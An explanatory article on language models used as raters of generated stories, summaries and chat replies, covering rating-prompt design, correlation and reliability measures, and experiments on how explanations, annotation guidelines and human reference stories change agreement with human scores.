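# Language models as raters of generated text: what explanations, annotation guidelines and human reference texts change

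## How does a language model rate a text, and how is it compared with human raters?

A rater model is a large language model that researchers prompt to score a text in place of human readers. They also call this practice "LLM-as-a-judge". They apply it to stories, summaries, chatbot answers and other generated text, usually to find out which of several systems writes best or whether a change to one system has improved it. These scores are useful only if they resemble the scores that careful readers would give, so research on rater models consists largely of comparing model and human scores for the same texts.

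Language models have only recently become common as raters. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 3,334 conference papers on natural language generation (NLG), the automatic production of text. Before 2023, fewer than 1% of the papers used a rater model. In 2025, 46% did, slightly more than the 43% that used human raters. Only 254 of the 679 papers with a rater model compared its scores with human ones.

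### The parts of a rating prompt

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and it computes the probabilities for each token from everything that stands before it. To obtain a rating, a researcher writes an input that calls for a number, lets the model continue, and picks the number out of the output. That input is the rating prompt. It needs four parts: a task, a criterion (the single quality at issue, such as coherence or surprise), the text, and a request for a score. Researchers often add guidelines, a reference text or a request for an explanation. An invented example has room for all of them:

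| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Task | Read the story below, which answers the request "Write about a lighthouse keeper who gets a letter." |
| Criterion | Rate its surprise: how unexpected the ending is. |
| Guidelines (optional) | 1: the ending is plain from the first lines. 3: the ending becomes plain halfway through. 5: the ending is unexpected, yet earlier details prepare for it. |
| Reference text (optional) | For comparison only, here is a story that a person wrote for the same request: "The envelope had no stamp…" |
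| Text | "Ilse had kept the light for thirty years… The letter was in her own handwriting." |
| Request for a score | Give a whole number from 1 to 5. |
| Explanation request (optional) | Then explain your score in two sentences. |

The guidelines are usually the written instructions that human annotators worked from. Without them, the model has to rely on the name of the criterion, perhaps a short definition, and whatever it learned in training about the difference between a 3 and a 4. The reference text gives the model something to compare the rated text with.

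In the score-first example, the model writes the number before the explanation, so the explanation cannot have affected the number. In an explanation-first prompt, the model writes the explanation first and then computes the probabilities for the number from a text that includes it. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*, used an explanation-first prompt, in which the model was told to write a concise analysis and then a new line starting with "Rating:".

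Most set-ups draw each token at random according to its probability, and a setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The same rating prompt can therefore yield a 3 on one run and a 4 on the next. Many researchers average several runs, which also produces finer scores. When Gao and colleagues ran GPT-4 Turbo once at temperature 0 on a scale of 1 to 5, 45% of its scores tied. Averaging ten runs at temperature 1 reduced the ties to 18%.

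The method described so far is pointwise rating, in which the model scores each text on its own. In pairwise rating, the model reads two texts and picks the better one. Raters then don't have to agree on what a score of 4 means, but the number of comparisons grows quickly as systems are added. If ten systems answer one request, pairwise rating requires 45 comparisons, while pointwise rating requires ten scores.

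### Why researchers turned to rater models

Human raters are slow and expensive, and for years the usual substitute was a measure of word overlap. The two best-known measures, BLEU and ROUGE, count the word sequences that a generated text shares with a human-written reference text. If the reference reads "the dog slept on the porch" and a system writes "a hound was dozing outside", they share no words, so the system gets no credit.

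This weakness is clear in stories, because one request can have many good answers. Chhun, Colombo and colleagues (2022), in *Of Human Criteria and Automatic Metrics*, compared 72 automatic measures with human scores for HANNA, a collection of 1,056 short stories. On individual stories, most of the measures correlated with the human scores at below 0.3, or between 0.3 and 0.5 at best. For coherence, none of the 72 did better than a simple count of repeated phrases. Reiter (2026), in *NLG Evaluation*, also objects that closeness to a human text is no longer a sensible measure of quality once a system may write better than people do.

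In *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluation?*, Chiang and Lee (2023) gave language models the same rating task as human raters. They took 200 story requests from an online writing forum, 200 stories that people had posted in reply, and 200 stories that GPT-2, a model from 2019, wrote for the same requests. They cut every story to under 150 words. Three certified English teachers rated all 400 stories from 1 to 5 on grammaticality, cohesiveness, likability and relevance to the request. Four language models then received the same instructions and questions, including a warning that careless workers would have their submissions rejected. For three of the models, a short script deleted phrases such as "out of 5" from the answers and took the first number left. The researchers read ChatGPT's answers themselves.

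The models T0 and text-curie-001 did not clearly separate the human-written stories from the generated ones. Text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT did, on all four criteria. Each cell below gives the mean score for human-written stories and then for GPT-2's.

| Criterion | Teachers | text-davinci-003 | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammaticality | 3.76 / 3.56 | 4.22 / 4.07 | 3.83 / 2.98 |
| Cohesiveness | 4.29 / 3.19 | 4.54 / 4.26 | 3.55 / 2.48 |
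| Likability | 3.78 / 2.59 | 3.99 / 3.84 | 2.44 / 1.59 |
| Relevance | 3.35 / 2.38 | 4.40 / 4.02 | 3.29 / 2.02 |

Hiring one teacher to rate 200 stories cost 140 US dollars, while using text-davinci-003 cost less than 5. The model ranked the two groups of stories in the same order as the teachers, but the gaps between its ratings differed in size. On likability, the teachers' ratings of the two groups differed by 1.19 points and the model's by 0.15. The teachers had also rated all of GPT-2's stories before the human-written ones. When Chiang and Lee hired three new teachers and mixed the stories, the grammaticality ratings were nearly equal (3.89 and 3.88), but the differences on the other three qualities remained.

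GPT-2 wrote weak stories, so this was a fairly easy test. A rater model can pass it by detecting a large average difference between the two groups, even if it is poor at ranking the stories within each group. To separate these two abilities, researchers need to measure agreement on individual texts.

### Correlation over texts and over systems

Most studies report a correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1. Pearson's $r$ measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. Let $a_i$ be the model's score for text $i$ minus the model's mean score, and $b_i$ the human score for the same text minus the human mean. Then

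$$r = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

Kendall's $\tau$ uses only the order. It takes every pair of texts and checks whether the model and the humans place the same one higher. With $C$ pairs in the same order, $D$ in opposite order, and $T_x$ and $T_y$ pairs that tie in only one of the two sets, the common version is

$$\tau_b = \frac{C-D}{\sqrt{(C+D+T_x)(C+D+T_y)}}$$

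If a model's scores always rise with the human scores, but along a curve, $\tau$ is 1 and $r$ is lower. But $\tau$ counts every reversed pair equally, even when the two systems are nearly equal in quality. *A Survey of Evaluation Metrics Used for NLG Systems* (2020) gives this as the reason the yearly machine-translation competition moved to Pearson's $r$ for comparing systems. Values of $r$ and $\tau$ are not interchangeable, and $\tau$ is usually smaller on the same data.

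The choice of what to correlate makes a larger difference than the choice of coefficient. Suppose that people and a rater model score four texts from each of three systems on a scale of 1 to 7:

| System | Human scores | Human mean | Model scores | Model mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 2, 3 | 2 | 3, 2, 2, 1 | 2 |
| B | 2, 3, 3, 4 | 3 | 4, 3, 3, 2 | 3 |
| C | 3, 4, 4, 5 | 4 | 5, 4, 4, 3 | 4 |

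System-level correlation compares the means, which are identical here, so $r$ is 1.0. Text-level correlation pools the twelve texts. Both sets of scores average 3, the products of the deviations from 3 sum to 2, and the squared deviations sum to 14 on each side, so $r$ is 2/14, or about 0.14. Kendall's $\tau_b$ is 0.13, with 26 pairs in the same order and 19 in opposite order. The model ranked the systems perfectly but ranked the texts within every system backwards, which doesn't show once each system's four scores are averaged.

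Papers also differ in how they measure agreement on individual texts. Some compute the correlation within each system and average the results, which gives −1.0 here. Others compute it across systems for each request, which gives 1.0 if the texts in the same position in each row answer the same request. Readers therefore need to know how the researchers grouped the scores to interpret a reported correlation.

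Real data show the same split in a milder form. Across the datasets of Gao and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo had an average correlation of 0.92 at the system level and 0.31 inside systems. One version of ROUGE had averages of 0.53 and −0.03, so it could rank systems to some extent but could not tell one system's better outputs from its worse ones. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared how people and a group of rater models rated behavioral traits in 300 model outputs. Correlations on individual outputs ranged from 0.14 to 0.60, and averaging the scores for each of the 25 models raised them substantially.

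The system-level figure is the relevant one for choosing between systems, but it is nearly useless for picking the best of twenty drafts. It also rests on few data points (ten in HANNA, one for each story-writing system), and a single very good or very bad system can inflate it. For this reason, Chhun and colleagues left the human-written stories, which people had scored far above the rest, out of their HANNA correlations.

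### What correlation misses

Adding 1 to every model score in the example leaves system-level $r$ at 1.0 and text-level $r$ at 0.14, because the formula subtracts the mean from each score. An addition to a rating prompt can therefore make a model much harsher or more generous without changing its correlation with human ratings. When Chiang and Lee asked text-davinci-003 to explain its ratings, no mean score moved by more than 0.16 points. This comparison of means cannot show whether the model ranked individual stories any better.

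*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) uses two measures that do change when scores shift. Bias is the average of model score minus human score, keeping the sign. Mean absolute error is the average size of the difference, ignoring the sign. In the worked example, the shift raises the bias from 0 to 1 and the mean absolute error from 1 to 1.5. Bias can be small even when individual errors are large, because errors in opposite directions cancel. When current models rated the sentiment of sentences on a scale of 1 to 7 in the paper's tests, the average bias was 0.07 points, while the typical error on a single sentence was 0.37.

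Where scores are categories, such as "correct" and "incorrect", researchers often use Cohen's kappa, which *Judge's Verdict* (2025) defines as

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

$P_o$ is the share of items on which two raters give the same label, and $P_e$ is the share on which they would match by chance. Krippendorff's alpha is a related measure that handles more than two raters. Both measures depend on how well raters' labels or values match, so neither can replace a correlation. For example, Chiang and Lee's teachers agreed moderately about which human-written stories were more relevant (the average $\tau$ between two teachers was 0.38) but hardly at all about the scores themselves (alpha was 0.05, barely above chance).

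### The ceiling that human disagreement sets

When people disagree about a text, no model can match all of them. The usual gauge of their reliability is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between texts and not from differences between raters. Averaging over more raters raises it. If a single rater has reliability $\rho_1$, the average of $n$ raters has

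$$\rho_n = \frac{n\rho_1}{1+(n-1)\rho_1}$$

In *SCRIBE* (2026), every item received at least eight human ratings. Reliability was between 0.245 and 0.400 for a single rater and between 0.72 and 0.84 for the average of eight.

Reliability limits how well a rater model can correlate with the average human score. That score is $X = T + E$, where $T$ is the score an unlimited pool of raters would give and $E$ is leftover noise. The reliability $\rho_n$ is the variance of $T$ divided by the variance of $X$. A perfect rater model would output $T$ exactly, so its Pearson correlation with $X$ would be $\sqrt{\rho_n}$, which is below 1 whenever there is noise. For *SCRIBE*, this ceiling is roughly 0.85 to 0.92. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) uses $\rho_n$ itself as the upper bound, which is too low because an ideal model would exceed it.

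For stories, the highest correlation a model can be expected to reach with human ratings can be very low. With three crowd workers per story, HANNA's ratings had a reliability of 0.28 for surprise and 0.56 for complexity, which limits even a perfect model to an expected correlation of about 0.53 and 0.75, respectively. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), by contrast, nine annotators had a mean pairwise correlation of 0.967, so noise in their ratings could explain little of a model's disagreement with them.

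Matching one ordinary human rater is much easier than rating perfectly. In *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), a study of scoring language learners' speech, a perfect model could reach 0.99 against the consensus of 80 raters on fluency, while a single trained rater reached 0.62. A model at 0.70 would be better than a typical rater but still far from the best possible score.

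Chiang and Lee reported Kendall's $\tau$ between text-davinci-003 and the teachers, and between pairs of teachers. In each cell, the first value is again for human-written stories and the second is for GPT-2's.

| Criterion | Model and teachers | Two teachers |
|---|---|---|
| Grammaticality | 0.14 / 0.12 | 0.25 / 0.15 |
| Cohesiveness | 0.18 / 0.14 | 0.26 / 0.18 |
| Likability | 0.19 / 0.22 | 0.09 / 0.12 |
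| Relevance | 0.38 / 0.43 | 0.38 / 0.41 |

The model appears to match or exceed a teacher on likability and relevance, but the comparison favors the model. The left-hand column compares the average of three model runs with the average of three teachers, which reduces noise on both sides, while the right-hand column compares individual teachers with each other. It would be fairer to correlate each teacher's ratings with the average of the other two. The table does show that agreement on single stories was modest for all raters, including the experts.

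### Self-consistency

A rater model's self-consistency is how closely it repeats its scores when a researcher runs the same rating prompt again. Chhun, Suchanek and Clavel (2024), in *Do Language Models Enjoy Their Own Stories?*, measured it by treating three runs of one model as three raters and computing their ICC. They advise caution in comparing the result with the ICC of human raters. The spread between a model's runs depends mostly on sampling settings such as temperature, rather than on differences in taste like those between people.

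High self-consistency does not mean that a model's ratings are accurate. On the likability of human-written stories, text-davinci-003 had an alpha of 0.49 across its three runs, against 0.08 among the teachers, but its $\tau$ with those teachers was 0.19. The model in the worked example would still rank every system's texts backwards even if it returned exactly the same scores a hundred times. A model that gives every text a 4 is also perfectly self-consistent, but Pearson's $r$ is then undefined because the formula divides by zero. In *BenGER* (2026), a test of legal reasoning in German, a rater model gave all 15 machine-written solutions the same score on some of the criteria.

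## What happened when all three additions were tested on the same stories?

In 2024, Chhun and colleagues tested all three additions on one collection of stories with four rater models. Asking for an explanation made little difference. Giving the models the annotators' guidelines lowered their agreement with human raters in most comparisons, which the researchers called counter-intuitive. Adding a human-written story for comparison lowered agreement on individual stories but seemed to slightly improve agreement on the ranking of story-writing systems. The rater models were small and the ranking covered only ten systems, so several of these differences could easily be noise.

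### The stories and their human ratings

The stories came from HANNA, which Chhun and colleagues had published two years earlier. It has 96 story requests, such as "You have become death, destroyer of worlds." Each request has one story by a person and one by each of ten systems, for a total of 1,056. Seven of the systems are general language models, including GPT-2, that the team trained further on stories. Other research groups had built the remaining three specifically to write stories.

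Three crowd workers scored every story from 1 to 5 on six criteria, giving 19,008 scores in all. In the table, reliability is the ICC of the three-worker average, and the last two columns give mean scores.

| Criterion | What it measures | Reliability | Human-written stories | Lowest to highest system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | How well the story matches the request | 0.48 | 4.17 | 2.09 to 2.81 |
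| Coherence | Whether the story makes sense | 0.29 | 4.43 | 2.38 to 3.31 |
| Empathy | How well the reader understood the characters' emotions | 0.34 | 3.22 | 1.74 to 2.47 |
| Surprise | How surprising the ending was | 0.28 | 3.15 | 1.56 to 2.22 |
| Engagement | How much the reader engaged with the story | 0.46 | 3.88 | 1.75 to 2.92 |
| Complexity | How elaborate the story is | 0.56 | 3.73 | 1.45 to 2.80 |

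The human-written stories score far higher than the systems' stories on every criterion, while many of the systems score nearly the same. On relevance, six of the ten systems have means between 2.39 and 2.54, each with a margin of error of about 0.16, so the human ratings give little basis for ranking those six.

The team rejected ratings that took a worker less than 30 seconds and asked workers to name the first character in each story to check that they had read it. But three workers did more than 78% of the work, so the average human score that the models had to match largely reflects those three people's taste.

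These workers saw a description of each of the five scores, along with the human-written story for the same request to help them calibrate their judgment. The 2024 experiment later gave these guidelines and reference stories to models.

Some of the guidelines change what a criterion means. For surprise, a story gets a 1 if its ending is "completely obvious from the start, or doesn't make any sense at all", and a 3 if the reader could have predicted the ending halfway through. Surprising endings get a 4 or a 5, and a 5 requires that the story contain enough clues to predict the ending. A rater without these descriptions might well give a nonsensical ending a 5, because nobody could have predicted it. For complexity, a story gets a 3 if it has at least one feature from a list that includes realistic characters, an intricate plot and precise descriptions, a 4 if it has at least two, and a 5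 if it has at least three.

There was good reason to expect the guidelines to help, because the models would use the same definitions as the people whose ratings they were supposed to match.

### The four prompts and the four models

Chhun and colleagues wrote four rating prompts. Each one asked about a single criterion.

| Prompt | What the model received |
|---|---|
| Score-only | The request, the story, and an instruction to rate it from 1 to 5 on the criterion, with a one-line definition |
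| Explanation | The same, plus "explain your answer" |
| Guidelines | The explanation prompt, plus the workers' five score descriptions for that criterion |
| Human-story | The explanation prompt, plus the human-written story for the same request, with an instruction not to rate it |

The guidelines prompt and the human-story prompt both also include a request for an explanation. Comparing each with the explanation prompt therefore isolates the effect of the guidelines or the human story. Comparing them with the score-only prompt would mix in the effect of requesting an explanation.

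All four prompts ended with the word "Rating:", so the model gave its score first. In a sample answer the researchers print, it rates a story 2 for empathy and then gives its reasons. The explanation therefore came too late to affect the score, though the request for one could have.

The rater models were StableBeluga-13B, Llama-2-13B-chat, Mistral-7B-OpenOrca and GPT-3.5 Turbo, here called Beluga, Llama, Mistral and ChatGPT. The first three have openly available weights and 7 or 13 billion parameters. The team also tried a smaller Llama model but dropped it because it failed at the task too often, for example by writing nonsensical conversations between itself and the user.

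Each model produced 76,032 ratings, three for each combination of story, prompt and criterion. Chhun and colleagues used small models because of this computing load. They set the temperature to 1 for the open models and 0.7 for ChatGPT, and used a script to extract the scores from the answers.

### Self-consistency

The models repeated themselves closely under every prompt. The table shows the ICC of Beluga's three runs, and the other models behaved similarly.

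| Criterion | Score-only | Explanation | Guidelines | Human-story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Coherence | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Empathy | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Surprise | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Engagement | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Complexity | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

Asking for an explanation changed almost nothing. Adding the human story raised self-consistency slightly on most criteria. Adding the guidelines clearly lowered it on every criterion except complexity, the only one with a checklist.

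These figures describe the average of three runs, so they understate what happens to a researcher who runs a prompt once. Solving the formula for $\rho_n$ for a single run gives

$$\rho_1 = \frac{\rho_3}{3 - 2\rho_3}$$

For a single run, the fall in the ICC for engagement from 0.92 to 0.79 becomes a fall from 0.79 to 0.56. Part of this fall may come from the model starting to give most stories similar scores, rather than from extra randomness, because the ICC compares the spread between stories with the spread between runs.

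Lower self-consistency could explain only a small part of why the guidelines reduced agreement with people. A correlation shrinks with the square root of reliability, so the fall in Beluga's average ICC from 0.88 to 0.82 should lower a text-level correlation by about 4%. The reduction should be close to zero at the system level, because each system's mean covers 96 stories and three runs.

### Mean scores

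The additions had larger effects on how generous the models were. The margins of error for these means are between 0.02 and 0.04.

| Model | Score-only | Explanation | Guidelines | Human-story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beluga | 3.48 | 3.38 | 3.06 | 3.28 |
| Llama | 3.48 | 3.52 | 3.21 | 2.82 |
| Mistral | 3.47 | 3.51 | 3.46 | 3.28 |
| ChatGPT | 1.52 | 1.47 | 1.62 | 1.60 |

Compared with the explanation prompt, the guidelines lowered Beluga's and Llama's ratings by about 0.3 points, left Mistral's almost unchanged and raised ChatGPT's by 0.15 points. The human story lowered the ratings of all three open models, Llama's by as much as 0.7 points, and again raised ChatGPT's slightly. Chhun and colleagues looked for a more specific pattern by criterion and by story-writing system but found none.

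ChatGPT's scores were nearly two points lower than the other models', partly because the open models also rated stories by newer language models, which Beluga and Mistral scored above the human-written ones. ChatGPT rated only the original HANNA stories. Human scores for those stories average 2.55, about a point higher than ChatGPT's, and the guidelines reduced that difference by only a tenth of a point.

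For the open models, it is harder to tell whether harsher scores were more accurate, because people did not rate the newer stories. Under the score-only prompt, Beluga was already slightly harsher than people on stories from both GPT-2 and HINT, the lowest-rated system. It gave GPT-2's stories an average of 2.63, against 2.72 from people, and HINT's 1.49, against 1.86. If the guidelines lowered Beluga's scores for these stories too, that moved them further from the human scores.

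### Agreement on the ranking of systems

All correlations in the experiment are Kendall's $\tau$. Chhun and colleagues computed one system-level correlation for each model, prompt and criterion, and the table averages these over the six criteria.

| Model | Score-only | Explanation | Guidelines | Human-story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beluga | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Llama | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
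| Mistral | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| ChatGPT | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.53 |

For comparison, individual human raters' scores had an average correlation of 0.73 with the mean human scores. Chhun and colleagues treat this as an upper bound because each rater's own scores are part of the mean. But Beluga exceeded it with the explanation prompt, which can happen when individual raters' scores are noisy. BARTScore, one of the best older automatic measures, reached 0.57.

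Shifts in a model's mean score were barely related to changes in its average correlation with human ratings. The human story lowered Llama's mean score by 0.7 points, but its ranking of the systems agreed with people's about as well as before. The guidelines moved Mistral's mean score by only 0.05 points but cut its average correlation from 0.55 to 0.44.

These differences are easier to judge as the number of system pairs that change order. The values are consistent with ten systems, which make 45 pairs, so one pair changing order moves $\tau$ by 2/45, or about 0.04. A model that scored at random would reach 0.51 or more in either direction about once in twenty tries. Several of the individual correlations are below 0.51.

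Beluga's gain from the explanation prompt looks fragile. Most of it comes from relevance, where $\tau$ rose from 0.49 to 0.78, while it stayed the same or fell on three of the other criteria. People scored six systems almost equally on relevance, and those six account for 15 of the 45 pairs of systems. A few changes in how Beluga ranked those six could have produced much of the gain. The other three models did slightly worse with the explanation prompt, so there is no good evidence that asking for an explanation helped.

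The evidence against the guidelines is more consistent. With them, $\tau$ was lower than with the explanation prompt in 18 of the 24 combinations of model and criterion, higher in five and the same in one. For Beluga and Llama it fell on all six criteria. The size of the fall is less certain than its direction. Llama's correlation on engagement dropped from 0.73 to 0.16, which means at least 13 pairs of systems changed order. Without engagement, Llama's average would have fallen from 0.61 to 0.51, a little over half as much as the drop in the table.

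With the guidelines, ChatGPT's correlation fell from 0.51 to 0.02 on empathy and from 0.58 to 0.11 on engagement, but rose from 0.04 to 0.36 on relevance and from 0.18 to 0.45 on surprise. The gain on surprise is consistent with the model having previously rewarded nonsensical endings, but Beluga and Llama got worse on the same criterion. The published correlations are absolute values, so one near zero may have been slightly negative.

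Adding the human story had more mixed results, with 12 combinations rising, nine falling and three not changing. Chhun and colleagues describe the overall effect as a small increase, which is true relative to the score-only prompt. Relative to the explanation prompt, Beluga's average fell by 0.05, Llama's and Mistral's rose by 0.02 and 0.03, and only ChatGPT's rose by much. All four models improved on relevance and got worse on coherence, but most of those changes are equivalent to ranking one or two pairs of systems differently.

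These counts can't replace a significance test. The 24 combinations share the same ten systems and the same human raters, who tended to rank the systems similarly on all six criteria. Falls in 18 of the 24 are therefore much weaker evidence than 18 independent results would be.

Chhun and colleagues tested the significance of differences between Beluga's scores under the score-only prompt and those of the other rater models and older automatic measures, but not of differences between prompts. At the system level, every p-value was above 0.11, even though Beluga's average was 0.13 higher than BARTScore's. The guidelines lowered Beluga's average by the same amount. A test between prompts would probably be more sensitive, because a model's scores under two prompts tend to rise and fall together. Other researchers could run one using the team's released data, which has about 150,000 ratings from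 two of the models and covers all four prompts.

### Agreement on individual stories

Text-level agreement was much lower. The 2024 paper pools all the stories before computing the correlation, as in the twelve-text example earlier. With the score-only prompt, Beluga averaged 0.25 over the six criteria, Mistral 0.20, ChatGPT 0.18 and Llama 0.16. The best older automatic measure in the comparison also reached about 0.18. Here the tests gave strong evidence that Beluga was better than many of the older measures, but weaker evidence that it was better than the other rater models.

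A value of 0.25 sounds worse than it is, given the noise in the human scores. The ceiling of $\sqrt{\rho_n}$ applies to Pearson's $r$. For Kendall's $\tau$ and normally distributed scores, it is roughly

$$\tau_{\max} \approx \frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\sqrt{\rho_3}$$

With HANNA's reliabilities, this gives a limit on attainable agreement of about 0.36 for surprise and coherence, 0.54 for complexity, and 0.44 on average. These limits are approximate because HANNA's scores are coarse and contain many ties. Beluga achieved somewhat more than half of the attainable agreement. Chhun and colleagues still concluded that the models could not be relied on to evaluate a single story.

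The explanation prompt left text-level correlations almost unchanged for all four models. Both the guidelines and the human story tended to lower them for every model. The guidelines had a similar effect on system-level correlations, but those had risen slightly with the human story.

Both results for the human story could occur if a model compares each generated story with the human one and gives it a lower score when the human story is very good. All ten generated stories for that request would then lose more points than the stories for a request with a weak human text. These shifts would add variation to the pooled scores, which would lower the text-level correlation unless people's scores shifted in the same way. But the shifts would cancel out when system means are compared, because every system's stories were rated alongside the same 96 human stories. The experiment did not test this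 explanation, but one could check it by computing the correlation within each request and then averaging.

Chhun and colleagues suspect that the models mainly rated formal quality (vocabulary, syntax and grammar), whatever criterion the prompt named. Human scores on the six criteria are correlated, so a model that rated only the quality of the prose would still agree with people to some extent on most of them. A careful definition of surprise would also do little to change its ratings. Beluga's explanations did use different words for different criteria, but it wrote them after the scores, so they are weak evidence of how it arrived at those scores. People who checked a sample of the explanations also found that in many of them Beluga made claims without pointing to anything in the story.

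### How the models' task differed from the workers' task

The human raters had both the guidelines and the human-written story, but no model prompt included both. Every prompt that included one of them also asked for an explanation. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the guidelines and the story work better together, or whether asking for an explanation interfered with them. Oddly, the models agreed with people better when the prompt asked only for a score than when it included the guidelines, even though the guidelines prompt was closer to what people had read.

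Length is one possible reason. The guidelines add five descriptions to the prompt, and the human story adds a second story. Chhun and colleagues note that they did not test models designed for long inputs, such as GPT-4. A small model may lose track of the story it is supposed to rate. If so, the extra text caused the harm, not the content of the guidelines. The study had no control prompt with irrelevant text of the same length, which could have separated the two explanations. It also used only one wording of each prompt, so we can't tell whether an effect came from the guidelines themselves or from how the prompt presented them.

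The human-story prompt raises a further problem for the 96 human-written stories, because each is itself the reference text for its request. HANNA's instructions warned the crowd workers that the two texts might be identical, but Chhun and colleagues do not say whether the models received the same text twice, a different reference or no reference. The choice would not affect the system-level correlations if they cover only the ten systems, as the values suggest, but it could affect the mean scores under that prompt.

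All four rater models are now several generations old, and the stories they rated came from even weaker systems. Human raters gave the best of those systems an average of 2.73, more than a point below the human-written stories. Many of the stories had obvious faults, such as characters or settings that kept changing, which a rater can notice without guidelines. Detailed score descriptions may be more useful for distinguishing between competent stories, but HANNA has few competent stories apart from the human-written ones.

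## Does asking for a written explanation bring ratings closer to people's?

Asking for an explanation can help, but how much depends on what the prompt would otherwise ask for. Chiang and Lee (2023), in *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, found that ChatGPT agreed with people much better when it had to explain its scores than when it had to output only a number. The gain over a prompt that left the form of the answer open was smaller for summaries and disappeared for chat replies. This probably explains much of why Chhun and colleagues saw almost no effect on the HANNA stories.

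### How an explanation can affect a score

An explanation can feed into the score only if the model writes it first. Let $x$ be the rating prompt, $e$ an explanation and $s$ a score. Score-first scores follow the probabilities $p(s \mid x)$. Over many runs, explanation-first scores follow

$$p(s) = \sum_e p(e \mid x)\, p(s \mid x, e)$$

which is an average over all the explanations the model might write.

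The guidelines in the example prompt reserve a 5 for an unexpected ending that earlier details prepare for. If the model first writes that "nothing before the last line hints that she wrote the letter" in the lighthouse story, it becomes less likely to give a 5, because the score now follows a sentence that rules a 5 out. But if the story did contain a hint and the model missed it, writing the explanation can make the score less accurate, because the score will be based on that mistake.

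Asking for the score first and the explanation second can't work in this way, but it can still change the score. The words "then explain your score" are part of $x$, so they affect the probabilities of every token that follows, including the score. The size and direction of that effect are hard to predict from the mechanism alone.

### Four ways of asking ChatGPT for a score

Chiang and Lee used two collections of texts that people had already rated. SummEval has 1,600 summaries, 16 for each of 100 news articles. Topical-Chat has 360 replies, six for each of 60 conversations. For each text and criterion, they sampled 20 answers from ChatGPT at temperature 1 and averaged the scores. They kept the task description and the criterion the same and changed only the end of the prompt.

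| Output form | How the prompt ended |
|---|---|
| Score only | A form marked "scores ONLY", with the name of the criterion |
| Free text | A question such as "How coherent is the summary?", with the scale and no limit on the answer |
| Score-first | An instruction to give the rating and explain it on the next line |
| Explanation-first | An instruction to give a concise analysis and then the rating on the next line |

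The next table shows the text-level correlations (Pearson's $r$) for SummEval, pooled over all 1,600 summaries.

| Output form | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 0.344 | 0.328 | 0.361 | 0.353 | 0.35 |
| Free text | 0.460 | 0.476 | 0.477 | 0.324 | 0.43 |
| Score-first | 0.557 | 0.473 | 0.451 | 0.509 | 0.50 |
| Explanation-first | 0.635 | 0.537 | 0.479 | 0.444 | 0.52 |

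For coherence, the correlation nearly doubled between the top and bottom rows. Explanation-first did slightly better than score-first on average, but worse on relevance. When only summaries of the same article are compared, both orders have an average Kendall's $\tau$ of 0.36, against 0.29 for free text and 0.21 for score only. Chiang and Lee recommend always asking for an explanation but don't favor either order.

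About half of the improvement came from replacing the score-only prompt with the free-text prompt, which doesn't ask for an explanation. The free-text prompt did better on three of the four criteria, even though ChatGPT mostly answered both prompts with just a number. Chiang and Lee conclude that the limits a prompt puts on the model's answer matter more than the text the model writes.

The wording of the questions may also have contributed. The free-text question for coherence explains the term, asking how well the summary's sentences fit together, while the score-only version doesn't. The question for relevance, the one criterion on which free text did worse, consists of two yes-or-no questions but uses a five-point scale. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate the effect of lifting the restriction.

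It is also unclear why score-first answers improved. Chiang and Lee suggest, but did not test, that when ChatGPT has to justify a score, it tends to pick one that is easy to justify, and that such scores are closer to people's. A control prompt could ask for some other text after the score, such as a one-line summary of the article. If that helped as much, the explanation would not be the cause.

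On Topical-Chat, explanations did no better than free text. These correlations compare replies within each conversation and then average over conversations. (In the paper's pooled results for this collection, the explanation-first row repeats the within-conversation values, so the pooled rows are not comparable.)

| Output form | Naturalness | Coherence | Engagingness | Groundedness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
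| Score only | 0.431 | 0.507 | 0.631 | 0.666 | 0.56 |
| Free text | 0.572 | 0.523 | 0.676 | 0.747 | 0.63 |
| Score-first | 0.621 | 0.472 | 0.610 | 0.771 | 0.62 |
| Explanation-first | 0.573 | 0.486 | 0.628 | 0.725 | 0.60 |

Both kinds of explanation did slightly worse than score only on coherence and engagingness. This may be partly because the Topical-Chat prompts describe what each score means, while the SummEval prompts only define the criterion. An explanation may help a model work out what a criterion requires, and help less when the prompt already describes this. Similarly, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) found that explanations added nothing once the prompt contained criteria and a reference. But the two collections also differ in task, scale and size, so this is only one possible interpretation.

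Asking for explanations made ChatGPT's ratings less sensitive to unrelated changes in the prompt. When Chiang and Lee began the SummEval prompts with a paragraph telling the model to be helpful, polite and honest, the average correlation with human ratings fell from 0.39 to 0.28 for a prompt that gave evaluation steps and asked only for a score. It stayed at about 0.49 for both prompts that asked for an explanation.

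### Evaluation steps that the model writes itself

The score-only form comes from G-Eval, a rating method that Liu, Iter and colleagues introduced in *G-EVAL* (2023). In this method, the model writes out its reasoning before it rates any text. The researchers give the model the task description and the criterion, followed by the heading "Evaluation Steps:", and the model continues with a numbered list. They then paste this list into every rating prompt for that criterion, and the model answers with only a score.

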